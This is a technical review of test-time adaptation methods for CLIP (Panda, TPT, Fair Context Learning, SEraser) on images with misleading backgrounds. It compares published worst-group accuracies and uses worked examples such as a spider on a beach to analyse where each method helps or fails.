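$\beta$ controls how much Panda subtracts. CLIP then compares $d_i$, instead of $v_i$, with the class descriptions. Panda can work alone or with a method such as Tent, which computes its entropy from the corrected vectors.

On severely corrupted CIFAR-10 images, Panda raised the accuracy of a CLIP model (ViT-B/32) from 59.0% to 61.6% on its own, and from 62.8% to 71.1% when the model also used Tent. DeYO also improved CLIP, to 65.5%, and accuracy rose to 68.3% when Deng and colleagues replaced DeYO's selection and weighting with their own subtraction. On ImageNet the gain was much smaller, from 29.0% to 29.4%. Panda also kept Tent from collapsing in one noisy test stream, which is a separate danger of online adaptation.

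Deng and colleagues describe traces of damage as spurious features, because noise can pull an image towards a class regardless of what the image shows. However, they tested Panda only on three collections of artificially damaged pictures, none of which pairs classes with misleading backgrounds. Their results therefore don't show whether Panda would help with Waterbirds.

There is reason to doubt it. With the corrected vector, the similarity between image $i$ and the description of class $c$ becomes

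$$d_i \cdot t_c = v_i \cdot t_c - \beta\, \bar{n} \cdot t_c$$

The last term is the same for every image in the batch. On its own, Panda can correct a general tendency to predict "landbird", but it shifts the scores of a gull in a forest and a gull at sea by the same amount, so the difference caused by the forest remains.

The theorem that Deng and colleagues use to justify the subtraction leads to the same conclusion. In their simplified model, accuracy depends on the correlation $r$ between the vector that Panda subtracts and the unwanted part of the image vector. If the unwanted part is as strong as the useful part, accuracy is 75% without correction. With $r = 0.8$ the best correction raises it to about 83%, and with $r = 0$ the best choice is to subtract nothing. $r$ can be high for noise because the same kind affects a whole batch. It is low for backgrounds that differ from image to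 image, because they have little in common with a shared average.

For such backgrounds, a method has to identify the spurious variation within the representation, as causal trimming aims to do. Panda's shared average might be enough for a fixed camera, where every picture has the same forest behind the birds.

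## Test-time prompt tuning of CLIP on images with misleading backgrounds

Test-time prompt tuning (TPT) applies entropy minimisation to CLIP, adapting to one image at a time and changing only the prompt. Shu, Nie and colleagues (2022) introduced it in *Test-Time Prompt Tuning for Zero-Shot Generalization in Vision-Language Models*, and the survey *Adapting Vision-Language Models Without Labels* (2025) calls it the first method for adapting pretrained vision-language models at test time. Several later methods have adopted its way of choosing which parts of an image to rely on, so a weakness there affects them too.

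### How TPT works

TPT adjusts the four vectors through which the words "a photo of a" enter CLIP's text encoder. For each test image, it goes through these steps:

1. Make 63 random crops of the image and enlarge them to full size. Together with the original, this gives 64 views.
2. Classify every view with the standard prompt and compute the entropy of each prediction.
3. Keep the 10% of views with the lowest entropy, which is about six.
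4. Average the class probabilities of the views in this set $S$.
5. Take one gradient step on the prompt, with a learning rate of 0.005, to lower the entropy of the average.
6. Classify the original image with the new prompt, then restore the old prompt for the next image.

The loss in step 5 is

$$L = H(\bar{p}), \qquad \bar{p}_c = \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{i \in S} p_{i,c}$$

where $H$ is the entropy and $p_{i,c}$ is the probability of class $c$ in view $i$. MEMO, which did badly on Waterbirds in the previous section, minimises the same kind of average but adjusts the whole network and uses every view. Shu and colleagues adjust the prompt because changing the encoders can distort what CLIP has already learned. When they compared different parts of CLIP, tuning the prompt gave the largest improvement and tuning the image encoder the smallest.

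Shu and colleagues call step 3 confidence selection. They drop the views CLIP is unsure about because they expect these to include random crops that miss the object. This assumes that confident views show the object. The assumption is reasonable if nothing else in the picture hints at the class, but if CLIP associates beaches with crabs, it may be confident about a crop that shows only sand.

TPT improves CLIP's accuracy under ordinary changes of image style and source. With the ViT-B/16 image encoder, it raised average accuracy on ImageNet and four variants from 59.1% to 62.4%. The largest gain was on ImageNet-A, a collection of photographs that a standard ResNet-50 misclassifies, where accuracy rose from 47.9% to 54.8%. In tests with a ResNet-50 image encoder, confidence selection added 1.4 points to the average and 3.0 on ImageNet-A. But these datasets don't vary the background while keeping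 the object the same, so they can't show whether confident views contain the object when the background is misleading.

### A spider on a beach

An invented example shows what can go wrong. CLIP has to decide whether a photograph of a spider on a beach shows a spider or a crab. The 64 views fall into three kinds:

| View | Number | Spider | Crab | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sand only | 10 | 5% | 95% | 0.20 |
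| Close crop of the spider | 20 | 80% | 20% | 0.50 |
| Spider and beach, including the original | 34 | 55% | 45% | 0.69 |

CLIP without adaptation narrowly classifies this image correctly. Averaging its predictions over all 64 views also gives spider, with 55%, and spider is the top prediction for 54 of them. TPT, however, keeps only the six views with the lowest entropy. All six show only sand, and their average prediction is 95% crab.

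The gradient step then makes the prompt favour "crab" more strongly on these views, and CLIP uses the same prompt to classify the original photograph. Suppose the step raises the crab score relative to the spider score by 0.3 on the sand crops and by 0.24 on the original, whose image vector is similar but not identical. The probability of crab then rises only from 95% to 96% on the sand crops, but from 45% to 51% on the original, which changes the answer from spider to crab.

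If the close crops had given spider a probability of 97%, TPT would have kept those instead and strengthened the correct answer. So TPT can help or harm on such an image, depending on whether CLIP is more confident about the animal or the background.

### What the gradient step can change

Sukumar and Thayasiyam (2026), in *What Entropy-Based View Selection Cannot See*, work out how the entropy loss acts on individual views. Let $z_{jc}$ be the score of class $c$ in view $j$. Lowering the loss pushes this score by

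$$-\frac{\partial L}{\partial z_{jc}} = \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{c'} p_{j,c}\,p_{j,c'} \log\frac{\bar{p}_c}{\bar{p}_{c'}}$$

If $c$ is the most probable class in the average, none of the logarithms is negative, so the loss pushes the score of that class up in every view that TPT has kept, including any view that favours another class. In the two-class beach example, the loss would push even a close crop of the spider towards crab if TPT had kept one.

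The factor $p_{j,c}\,p_{j,c'}$ is small when a view is almost certain of one class, so the most confident views contribute the least to the gradient. A small gradient from the sand crops still leads to a full-sized change in the prompt, because TPT uses the AdamW optimiser and resets it for each image. On its first step, AdamW moves each number in the prompt by about the learning rate, however small the gradient.

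This describes the push on each score separately, but the scores depend on the same few prompt vectors and can't move independently. Sukumar and Thayasiyam found that the actual changes went in the predicted direction only 61.5% of the time, so the formula explains a tendency rather than the outcome for every image.

Farina, Franchi and colleagues (2024) had already studied how lowering the entropy affects the averaged prediction in *Frustratingly Easy Test-Time Adaptation of Vision-Language Models*. Sukumar and Thayasiyam summarise their result as showing that the entropy step leaves the top class of that average largely unchanged. So once TPT has chosen the sand crops, lowering the entropy is unlikely to change the top class of their average from crab to spider. Any correction would have to come from choosing different views before the entropy step.

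If the step rarely changes the top class, a method can skip it and answer with the average, as Farina and colleagues do in ZERO. ZERO keeps the confident views and sets the softmax temperature to zero, so each of these views in effect counts as one vote for its top class. Farina and colleagues report that ZERO is almost 10 times faster than TPT and needs 13 times less memory. Dropping entropy minimisation would not help in the beach example, however, because ZERO still uses entropy to select the views and would count six votes for crab.

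Despite this result, the gradient step can do harm in TPT. The result concerns the average over the selected views, whereas TPT answers with its prediction for the original photograph. Without the step, that prediction would be CLIP's own. The sand crops can therefore affect TPT's answer only through the step, and in the example they change it from right to wrong.

The same distinction matters for a measurement by Sukumar and Thayasiyam. They varied one stage of the procedure at a time on ImageNet-A and found that the choice of views accounted for 18.94 percentage points of accuracy, how they were combined for 2.13, and the gradient step for −0.03. They conclude that the gradient step can be removed. But they used the averaged prediction as the answer and did not run TPT's own code, so the figures apply to methods that produce their answer the way ZERO does.

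### How well confidence identifies useful views

Sukumar and Thayasiyam tested entropy as a way of choosing views. They looked at errors that a better choice could have corrected, where the averaged prediction was wrong but at least one of the 64 views gave the right class. These made up 49% to 73% of all errors, depending on the dataset and model. The spider on the beach would be one of them, because 54 of its views favour the right answer.

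The test measures, for each image, how often entropy ranks a correct view ahead of an incorrect one, where 50% is chance. For a CLIP model with a ViT-B/16 encoder, the figure was 78.8% over all images and 50.3% on the correctable errors. For one with a ResNet-50 encoder, it was 73.8% and 50.1%. Selecting images on which the average is wrong could itself produce a low figure, because confident views tend to agree with one another. To rule this out, the errors were found using a random half of the views, and the ranking was tested on the other half.

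Entropy ranked views at chance level, but choosing views by entropy still helped slightly on the correctable errors, giving 20.2% accuracy compared with 17.2% for a random choice. Choosing views with the true labels gave 84.0%, so entropy achieved little of the possible improvement. Confidence is useful for choosing views mostly on images that CLIP already classifies correctly.

These are ordinary test images, and the errors have many causes. When the background systematically points to the wrong class, confidence could perform worse than chance, as it did for Lee and colleagues' ResNets on the worst group of Waterbirds.

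Other ways of choosing views have related problems. *On the Test-Time Zero-Shot Generalization of Vision-Language Models* (Zanella and Ayed, 2024) presents MTA, which replaces the confidence threshold with an "inlierness" score that gives more weight to views whose image vectors lie close to many others. In the beach example, this could favour views of the sand, since patches of sand look alike. Sukumar and Thayasiyam tested two simpler, similar measures: a view's closeness to the centre of all views and its similarity to the original image. On correctable errors, both ranked correct views slightly behind incorrect ones (45.4% and 46.8%). They did not test MTA's score.

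They suggest using the size of each crop, which is available because the program generates the crops. Crops cover between 8% and 100% of the image, and a small one is more likely to miss the object. Combining the entropy ranking with a ranking by size raised average accuracy over 15 datasets from 63.2% to 64.2%, with gains on 14 of them. Part of this gain may come from tuning, since they fitted two settings for their rule and none for the standard one. They also tested two explanations for the gain and rejected both. In the beach photograph, preferring large crops would avoid views that show only sand, but the large crops would still contain the sand along with the spider. At best, this would return the answer to roughly what CLIP predicts for the whole photograph.

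### CamelDeer and SpiderCrab

Testing TPT directly requires images in which the background suggests the wrong class. In *Spurious Feature Eraser*, Ma, Zhu and colleagues (2024) use Waterbirds and two datasets of their own. They consider the existing benchmarks a poor fit for models like CLIP because the shortcuts in them usually come from a particular training set that CLIP never used, and because CLIP's training data, which come from the web, may include the test images or very similar ones.

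The shortcut-to-evaluate (S2E) procedure starts from associations that CLIP is likely to have picked up. It takes two animals that the model easily confuses, such as camels and deer, and the habitats where people expect to see them: camels in the desert and deer on grassland. It then swaps the habitats and prompts image generators such as DALL-E and Midjourney for camels on grassland and deer in the desert. It discards pictures that don't meet its criteria, for instance because the animal is missing. The resulting dataset is CamelDeer. SpiderCrab, built the same way, includes spiders on a beach.

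Newly generated pictures have the advantage that they can't have been in CLIP's training data. But generated animals may differ from photographed ones in texture, lighting and, above all, size and position. Size and position matter for TPT because they determine how many random crops miss the animal. An image generator may also have trouble with unusual combinations and give a deer in the desert some features of a camel. If CLIP then misclassified the deer, the error would not be entirely due to the background.

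Ma and colleagues also had a stake in the outcome. They chose the animals because they were difficult, decided which pictures to keep, and used the datasets to promote a competing method, SEraser, which trains the prompt so that the background doesn't favor any class. Nothing suggests that they selected pictures on which TPT fails, and TPT did not fail on SpiderCrab. Still, the datasets can show that TPT can fail but can't be used to estimate how often it fails on real photographs.

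For CLIP without adaptation and the three other methods that make no random changes to the images, the published worst-group accuracies on both datasets are multiples of 0.4 percentage points, which is consistent with 250 images per group. If each dataset has two groups of this size, one per animal, the average and worst-group accuracies determine the accuracy on the better-classified animal. For CLIP without adaptation, that would be 100% on CamelDeer and 90% on SpiderCrab. The exchanged habitat would then mislead CLIP mainly for one animal in each pair.

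### Results with misleading backgrounds

Ma and colleagues ran TPT on a CLIP model with the image encoder ViT-B/32. The table gives accuracy in percent.

| Dataset | CLIP, average | TPT, average | CLIP, worst group | TPT, worst group | Change in worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 67.67 | 66.88 | 40.04 | 34.38 | −5.66 |
| CamelDeer | 83.20 | 77.67 | 66.40 | 55.33 | −11.07 |
| SpiderCrab | 66.00 | 83.53 | 42.00 | 72.53 | +30.53 |

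On Waterbirds, TPT hardly changed average accuracy but lowered worst-group accuracy by almost six points, much as Tent did on ResNets. But TPT does not change the normalisation layers and resets the prompt for every image, so neither new batch statistics nor accumulated errors can explain its drop.

The drop on CamelDeer is larger, at 11 points. If the group has 250 images, TPT misclassified about 28 more of them than CLIP did. An accuracy near 55% on that many images is uncertain by about six points in either direction, so the drop is unlikely to be pure chance, but a difference of two or three points would mean little.

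Ma and colleagues attribute the failures to confidence selection. In an example from their CamelDeer pictures, CLIP is more confident about the desert background than about the animal in front of it, so TPT relies on the desert. This is the same mechanism as in the beach example, and it is consistent with both drops. But their evidence for it is an illustration, and they did not report how many of the selected views showed only background or whether TPT's new errors occurred on those images.

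There is better evidence that backgrounds cause many of CLIP's errors before adaptation. When Ma and colleagues masked the backgrounds of images given to unadapted CLIP, worst-group accuracy rose to 87.20% on CamelDeer, 90.40% on SpiderCrab and 51.53% on Waterbirds.

### Why TPT helped on SpiderCrab

The gain of 30 points on SpiderCrab also needs an explanation, which Ma and colleagues do not offer. The most likely reason is that the confident crops there mostly show the spider. CLIP recognises the spiders well without the beach, and a close crop removes much of it.

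This can't fully explain the difference between the two datasets, because CLIP also recognises the animals in CamelDeer well without their backgrounds. Perhaps CLIP associates deserts with camels more strongly than beaches with crabs, so that a crop of empty desert gives a more confident prediction than a crop of empty beach. Or the spiders may fill more of the picture, leaving fewer crops without one. Either would lead TPT to select the animal in one dataset and the background in the other.

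Another possibility is that the new prompt makes CLIP predict "spider" more often, whatever the image shows. That would raise accuracy on spiders and lower it on crabs. But if the two groups are equally large, accuracy on crabs also rose, from 90.0% to 94.5%, which makes this explanation less likely.

Researchers could choose between the remaining explanations with a fairly simple experiment. They would record the views that TPT keeps, check whether each contains the animal, and compare images on which TPT corrected CLIP with images on which it introduced an error. The three results establish that TPT can either reduce or increase the harm from a misleading background, but the reason for the difference will remain a guess until someone runs this experiment.

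In the same paper, TPT had mixed results on difficult classes from three other datasets. It raised accuracy from 42.1% to 49.7% on ImageNet-A and from 23.2% to 29.6% on Tiny-ImageNet, but lowered it from 12.1% to 8.7% on CUB-200, a dataset of bird images. These figures don't isolate the effect of the background.

### Fair Context Learning

If lowering entropy can strengthen the wrong cue, one response is to use a different loss, as Yun, Masukawa and colleagues (2026) do in *Fair Context Learning for Evidence-Balanced Test-Time Adaptation in Vision-Language Models*. Like TPT, Fair Context Learning (FCL) adapts the prompt to a single image and resets it before the next.

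Yun and colleagues attribute the problem to visual evidence that several classes share. In their example of a green sleeping bag on grass, many crops show a green texture, a long shape and an outdoor setting, which also fit the class "tank". These crops can therefore produce the same wrong prediction. Minimising entropy makes the model more confident in that prediction, and a vote among the crops counts the same mistake repeatedly.

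They express this as an assumption about image vectors. For a view $k$ of an image whose true class is $y$, the vector $v_k$ is roughly a sum of parts:

$$v_k \approx v_k^{\text{com}} + v_k^{\,y} + \sum_{j \neq y} v_k^{\,j} + \varepsilon_k$$

The first part is evidence shared by several plausible classes, the second is evidence specific to the true class, the sum contains evidence specific to other classes, and $\varepsilon_k$ is noise. CLIP's score is a dot product with a text vector, so it splits into the same parts. Cropping strengthens some parts and weakens others. CLIP makes an error when the shared evidence lies closer to the text vector of a wrong class and outweighs the class-specific evidence.

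The remedy is to change the prompt until the common evidence no longer favours either class in a pair:

$$v_{ij}^{\text{com}} \cdot t_i \approx v_{ij}^{\text{com}} \cdot t_j$$

On the beach, the sand would then add equally to the scores for "spider" and "crab", and the animal itself would decide.

FCL works in two steps. The first, called exploration, looks for plausible classes. FCL makes 64 views of the image, keeps the 30% with the lowest entropy, and selects as candidates the ten classes that most often rank first in those views.

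The second step, calibration, starts by finding the evidence that candidate classes share. FCL blacks out random parts of the image 400 times and records how much this lowers the log-probability of each candidate. If covering a region makes "tank" less probable, the region counts as evidence for "tank". This gives one map per class. FCL multiplies the maps of two classes to find regions that matter to both, weights the image by the product, and encodes the result. It then takes two gradient steps on the prompt so that CLIP assigns the two classes nearly equal probability when given only this weighted image. A second loss keeps the text vectors near their original positions. Finally, FCL repeats the vote among the candidates with the new prompt.

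FCL no longer minimises entropy, but it still uses entropy to choose views, both before and after calibration. Yun and colleagues justify this by arguing that low-entropy views contain strong evidence for the true class. Their derivation shows that a large lead for the true class makes entropy low. But low entropy doesn't imply that the true class leads, since a large lead for a wrong class makes entropy just as low, as with the sand crops.

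They also report that entropy was lower in views with more class-specific evidence. However, they measured evidence for the class that CLIP predicted, whether or not it was correct, so for a view showing only sand, they could have been measuring evidence for "crab".

### How much FCL improves accuracy

With ViT-B/16, FCL averaged 64.22% on ImageNet and its four variants, compared with 59.10% for CLIP, 62.42% for TPT and 63.84% for ZERO. On ten specialised datasets covering subjects such as flowers, cars and satellite images, it averaged 65.83%, compared with 63.71% for CLIP and 64.85% for TPT.

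FCL's lead over TPT on the specialised datasets depends on one collection of aircraft types, where FCL reached 34.17% and no other method exceeded 25%. Over the other nine datasets, TPT averages 69.44% and FCL 69.35%. On general objects and pets, two datasets that CLIP already handles well, FCL did worse than CLIP without adaptation. Yun and colleagues suggest that calibration may add noise when images and text already match well.

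Calibration with the new loss added 1.15 points on average over exploration alone and improved results on eight of the ten datasets. FCL also took less time and memory than TPT in the paper's ImageNet measurements, at 0.64 seconds per image and about 1 GB, compared with 0.78 seconds and 13 GB.

All these figures are overall accuracies. Yun and colleagues report no worst-group accuracy and did not test FCL on Waterbirds, CamelDeer or SpiderCrab. Their results show that a method can compete with TPT on the usual benchmarks without minimising entropy, but not that FCL relies less on misleading backgrounds than TPT does.

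Those three datasets could be a problem for FCL because they have only two classes. The two probabilities add up to one, so covering a region can't lower both, and no region counts as evidence for both classes in the intended sense. FCL would still produce a map of common evidence, but the map could highlight the wrong regions.

In the beach example, the whole photograph gives 55% spider and 45% crab. Suppose that one mask hides the spider, leaving 95% crab, and another hides the sand, leaving 80% spider. FCL measures evidence as the rise in the negative log-probability:

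| Hidden region | Evidence for spider | Evidence for crab | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spider | 2.40 | −0.75 | 1.65 |
| Sand | −0.37 | 0.81 | 0.44 |

FCL applies a softmax to each map before multiplying them, so the product depends on the sum of the two values, which is larger for the spider than for the sand. Calibration would therefore make CLIP undecided mainly about the animal, although the sand is misleading the model. The calculation is weak evidence about FCL on ImageNet, because real masks cover scattered patches rather than whole objects, and with ten candidates, probability can move to other classes. It is still a reason to measure worst-group accuracy on two-class datasets such as Waterbirds before assuming the new loss helps.

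## Spurious Feature Eraser: teaching the prompt to be undecided about the background

Fair Context Learning tries to make CLIP neutral about evidence that several classes share, but it has to infer where that evidence lies from CLIP's own predictions. Spurious Feature Eraser (SEraser) pursues a similar aim more directly. It gives CLIP a picture that should not indicate the class, such as a beach without the spider, and adjusts the prompt until CLIP favours neither class. Ma and colleagues built CamelDeer and SpiderCrab for this method. All the models in this section are vision-language models, and most results come from CLIP with the ViT-B/32 image encoder.

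### CLIP's predictions without the background

SEraser builds on the masking results from the previous section. Ma and colleagues removed the beach from SpiderCrab's spider images using Segment Anything (SAM), a Meta model that outlines objects in images. CLIP's accuracy on the spiders rose from 42% to 90%, with no change to its parameters or the prompt. CLIP had therefore already learned to tell most of these spiders from crabs, but the beach caused it to misclassify many of them.

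Their example pictures show the same thing. For a deer in the desert, CLIP gave "camel" a probability of 81%. It gave "deer" 97% for the deer alone and "camel" 99% for the empty desert. For a crab on a white fishing net, which stands in for a spider's web, CLIP gave "spider" 56%. It gave the correct class 76% for the crab alone and "spider" 60% for the net alone.

The observation carries over less well to Waterbirds. Even with the background masked, CLIP did only about as well as chance on the worst group, so something other than the masked-out background must have caused many of the errors. The masks may be part of the problem, because Ma and colleagues cut out rectangles around the objects, and a rectangle around a bird still contains some background. The class names may also contribute, since the word "landbird" is rare in web captions.

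### How SEraser changes the prompt

SEraser adapts to one test image at a time and leaves both encoders as they are. The procedure has four steps:

1. Make one or more auxiliary images that contain what CLIP should disregard.
2. Classify them with the current prompt and measure how far the predictions are from uniform, meaning equal probability for every class.
3. Adjust the prompt vectors to reduce that distance.
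4. Classify the original image with the new prompt.

The distance in step 2 is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. Let $p$ be the prediction for an auxiliary image and $q$ the uniform distribution, which gives each of the $K$ classes a probability of $1/K$. Then

$$\text{KL}(p\,\|\,q) = \sum_c p_c \log\frac{p_c}{1/K} = \log K + \sum_c p_c \log p_c = \log K - H(p)$$

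Because $\log K$ is constant, minimising this loss maximises entropy. If CLIP assigns a photo of an empty beach a 95% probability of "crab" and 5% of "spider", the entropy is 0.199 and $\log 2$ is 0.693, so the loss is about 0.495 nats (natural-log units). At 60% for "crab" the loss is 0.020, and at 50% it is zero.

DualTTA also raises entropy, but for the very prediction it is meant to correct, so that prediction can move no further than 50%. SEraser raises the entropy of the prediction for a different image, so the prediction for the original image can change from the wrong class to the right one.

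The beach example from the previous section shows how this can both help and hurt. Let $z$ be the crab score minus the spider score. The sand alone has $z = 2.94$, which corresponds to 95% crab. Suppose the sand adds 80% of that value, or 2.36, to the $z$ of any photograph taken on this beach, and that tuning the prompt removes exactly this amount.

| Picture | $z$ before | Crab, before | $z$ after | Crab, after |
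|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sand only | 2.94 | 95% | 0 | 50% |
| Spider on the sand | −0.20 | 45% | −2.56 | 7% |
| Half-buried crab on the sand | 2.06 | 89% | −0.30 | 43% |

CLIP was nearly undecided about the spider and now recognises it with confidence, whereas TPT made it classify the same photograph as a crab. But CLIP had classified the half-buried crab correctly only because of the sand. The crab by itself looks slightly more like a spider, so CLIP now gets it wrong.

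With two classes, the derivative of SEraser's loss with respect to $z$ is $z\,p\,(1-p)$, the entropy formula from the first section with its sign reversed. A step therefore moves $z$ towards zero. The derivative is largest when CLIP is about 82% certain, then falls to 0.14 at 95% and 0.05 at 99%. The gradient is therefore small for a background like the empty desert, where CLIP is almost sure of the wrong animal, though an optimiser that rescales gradients, such as AdamW, would largely compensate. Swapping $p$ and $q$ in the divergence would also help, because the derivative would then be $p - 0.5$, which remains large for confident predictions.

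### Choosing the auxiliary images

Ma and colleagues describe three ways to obtain auxiliary images. In one, somebody marks the spurious part of an image, and SEraser uses exactly that part. In medicine, this could be everything outside the area a doctor has outlined. In the experiments, SAM, rather than an expert, supplies the background.

Without such marks, SEraser can use small pieces of the test image itself. It divides the image into an eight-by-eight grid and takes the four corner patches. These differ from one another more than neighbouring patches would, and they usually don't contain the object, since photographers tend to put the subject near the middle. But Ma and colleagues give a more general justification, which is that a model should not decide on a class from a fragment.

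Another source is a reference collection that contains none of the classes in question. For a photograph of a bird, SEraser could search pictures of aircraft for the ones whose image vectors are most similar to the photograph's. An aircraft against the sky should not make CLIP favour one species of bird over another. This variant is not strictly test-time adaptation, because it needs images besides the test data.

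Patches sometimes contain part of the object. Ma and colleagues argue that this does little harm because the method imposes only a soft constraint. If CLIP learns to be undecided about one leg of a spider, it can still recognise the whole spider. By contrast, a method that makes the model rely on a chosen region goes wrong whenever it chooses the wrong one. The argument is reasonable for small fragments, but the leg and the spider share one prompt and have related image vectors, so flattening the prediction for the leg also weakens the evidence from the spider. If the auxiliary image contained the entire animal, SEraser would be training CLIP to be undecided about the object it has to recognise.

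### Results with a segmented background

On Waterbirds, CamelDeer and SpiderCrab, SEraser gets the background from SAM and is compared with two other methods that receive the same information. Plain masking removes the background and classifies what is left, without any adaptation. The second method, Alpha-CLIP (Sun, Fang and colleagues, 2023), adds a fourth input channel to CLIP's image encoder, next to red, green and blue. The channel is 1 for every pixel in the region of interest and 0 elsewhere, which marks the region without removing the rest of the image. The new channel's weights start at zero, so the model initially behaves like ordinary CLIP, and it learns to use the channel through further training on millions of pairs of image regions and texts.

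The table gives accuracy in percent.

| Dataset | Measure | CLIP | Masking | Alpha-CLIP | SEraser |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | average | 67.67 | 71.97 | 67.59 | 78.24 |
| Waterbirds | worst group | 40.04 | 51.53 | 43.15 | 65.25 |
| CamelDeer | average | 83.20 | 93.60 | 92.00 | 95.67 |
| CamelDeer | worst group | 66.40 | 87.20 | 84.40 | 91.60 |
| SpiderCrab | average | 66.00 | 91.40 | 86.20 | 95.33 |
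| SpiderCrab | worst group | 42.00 | 90.40 | 86.00 | 94.67 |

SEraser raised worst-group accuracy by 25 to 53 points over unadapted CLIP. On CamelDeer and SpiderCrab, masking the background alone achieves over four fifths of that gain, so most of it comes from knowing where the background is. SEraser beats masking by 4.4 points on CamelDeer and 4.3 on SpiderCrab, or about 11 of the 250 pictures in each group. That lead is modest and some of it could be chance, although it appears on both datasets.

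The lead on Waterbirds is much larger, at 13.7 points, and the test set is also larger. Ma and colleagues ran SEraser with three random seeds and reported a spread of about one point in worst-group accuracy on each dataset, so variation between runs does not explain the Waterbirds lead.

TPT did far worse than SEraser on all three datasets, but the comparison was uneven. TPT gets no mask, and in these runs it used 32 views per image, half the usual number.

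### The second loss

The paper presents it as an advantage that SEraser "only needs to identify potential spurious features". The results in the table required more than that. On these three datasets, Ma and colleagues also minimise the entropy of the prediction for the part of the image that should be kept. Leaving any weighting aside, with $x_b$ for the background and $x_f$ for the foreground, the loss is

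$$L = \text{KL}\big(p(x_b)\,\|\,q\big) + H\big(p(x_f)\big)$$

They add random alterations to the images so that the prompt cannot satisfy both terms in some trivial way.

An earlier version of the paper, from March 2024, reports what each term contributes on Waterbirds. Unadapted CLIP and masking are included for comparison.

| Loss | Average | Worst group |
|---|---|---|
| None (CLIP) | 67.67 | 40.04 |
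| None (masking) | 71.97 | 51.53 |
| Undecided about the background | 68.12 | 48.96 |
| Confident about the foreground | 71.85 | 51.09 |
| Both | 78.24 | 65.25 |

The term the method is named after achieved less by itself than masking the background. Ma and colleagues explain that lowering CLIP's confidence about the background also lowers its confidence about the bird, so it misclassifies borderline images. Entropy minimisation alone gives almost the same result as masking, because it makes CLIP more confident in its existing prediction for the cut-out bird.

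It is less obvious why the two terms together do so much better than either alone, or than masking. An invented example suggests one possible reason. Suppose CLIP assigns "landbird" a probability of 88% for the forest behind a waterbird and 57% for the cut-out bird. Masking then returns the wrong answer, and minimising entropy on the cut-out would strengthen it. Bringing the forest prediction to 50% shifts its log-odds by about 2 towards "waterbird". If the log-odds for the cut-out shift half as far, perhaps because the rectangle still contains some trees, CLIP now gives "waterbird" 67% for the cut-out. Entropy minimisation then strengthens the correct answer.

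If this is what happens, the second loss carries the same risk as Tent and TPT. When the shift is too small to change a wrong answer for the cut-out, SEraser makes CLIP more confident in that answer. The step is still safer than in TPT because the background can no longer cause the error directly.

The second loss also weakens the claim that SEraser requires identifying only the spurious part. A segmenter that finds the background also finds the foreground, and SEraser uses both in these experiments.

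### Finding the object

Segmentation was fairly easy here. Each picture in CamelDeer and SpiderCrab shows one kind of animal, and Ma and colleagues prompted SAM with "the animals in the image". On Waterbirds they gave it no description, and they report that it still separated the scenes well except where the background was complicated.

*Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?* examines how to choose which object to keep when an image contains several. Its method, OCCAM, uses a segmentation model to outline everything in the image, encodes each piece separately, and picks the piece most likely to be the foreground. Outlining the objects proved easier than picking the right one. On ImageNet-D, a set of computer-generated images with misleading backgrounds, accuracy was 78.5% with outlines from a segmentation model and 71.5% with outlines from FT-Dinosaur, a leading method that learns to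 separate objects without labelled outlines. On Waterbirds and two similar datasets, masking brought accuracy close to 100% when the right piece was selected.

A segmenter removes the need to rely on CLIP's confidence only when it is clear which object in the image matters. One of OCCAM's selection rules chooses the piece of the image for which the classifier gives the true label the highest probability. This rule requires knowing the true label, so it can measure how good the outlines are but can't be used in practice. The alternative picks a piece by the entropy of the predictions, averaged over several models, so it still depends on confidence.

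Ma and colleagues also ran their method without a segmenter on the same datasets. They cut the whole image into small patches and shuffled them, much as DeYO does, to imitate a background. They used the intact image as the part to keep.

| Dataset | CLIP, worst group | SEraser without segmenter | SEraser with segmenter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 40.04 | 48.78 | 65.25 |
| CamelDeer | 66.40 | 67.47 | 91.60 |
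| SpiderCrab | 42.00 | 64.27 | 94.67 |

In this form, the method still raised worst-group accuracy on all three, but on CamelDeer almost all of the benefit disappeared. The second loss may be responsible, because it now applies to the whole picture and so rewards CLIP for becoming more confident that the deer in the desert is a camel. Shuffling may also make a desert unrecognizable to CLIP, which would leave the first loss with little to correct.

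### Difficult classes from ordinary datasets

For real photographs without masks, Ma and colleagues used corner patches, reference images, or both. They tested SEraser on the same difficult classes as TPT, from CUB-200, ImageNet-A and Tiny-ImageNet, which covers everyday objects and animals. The comparison includes RoboShot, which edits the image vector using descriptions from a language model. Accuracy is in percent.

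| Method | Tiny-ImageNet | CUB-200 | ImageNet-A |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 23.2 | 12.1 | 42.1 |
| TPT | 29.6 | 8.7 | 49.7 |
| RoboShot | 49.2 | 25.5 | 38.9 |
| SEraser, corner patches | 42.4 | 26.2 | 47.4 |
| SEraser, reference images | 41.2 | 24.2 | 45.4 |
| SEraser, both | 42.8 | 28.9 | 49.7 |
| SEraser, random patches | 42.4 | 30.9 | 47.0 |

RoboShot beat SEraser by more than six points on Tiny-ImageNet, and TPT matched it on ImageNet-A. SEraser with both kinds of auxiliary image had the best average over the three datasets, 40.5% against 37.9% for RoboShot, because it did reasonably well on each. Alpha-CLIP scored higher on all three, including 76.0% on Tiny-ImageNet, but Ma and colleagues discount those results because its developers had trained the released model on ImageNet images.

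To test the soft-constraint argument, Ma and colleagues replaced the corner patches with patches from anywhere in the image, which often contain part of the object. The row for random patches gives the results. Accuracy stayed about the same on two datasets and rose by almost five points on CUB-200, which supports their claim that erasing some causal content does little harm.

It also raises doubts about where the improvement comes from. If SEraser worked by making CLIP ignore the background, patches of background should do better than patches of bird, and here they did not. Another explanation is that CLIP is biased towards some class names regardless of what an image shows. Almost any fragment would reveal this bias, and tuning the prompt towards a uniform prediction would reduce it.

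The PACS results in the earlier version of the paper suggest the same thing. PACS contains photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches of seven kinds of object, so its groups differ in style. Masking the background raised worst-group accuracy only from 59.08% to 60.71%, while SEraser raised it to 68.73%, or 67.68% without a segmenter. Ma and colleagues say that CLIP has no shortcut based on style, because its training data were so varied. If so, the improvement of almost ten points must have another cause, possibly a more even treatment of the class names.

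Testing only difficult classes makes this harder to settle. CLIP does badly on a class if it seldom predicts that class, so evening out its predictions across classes would raise accuracy on the classes in the test. The same change could lower accuracy on the classes CLIP now predicts more often, but the published paper gives no figures for those. TPT's result on CUB-200 shows that not every change of prompt helps on difficult classes. Still, the test would be more informative if it included all the classes, or a comparison with auxiliary images that were blank or contained only noise. If blank images worked as well as corner patches, the gain would have little to do with backgrounds.

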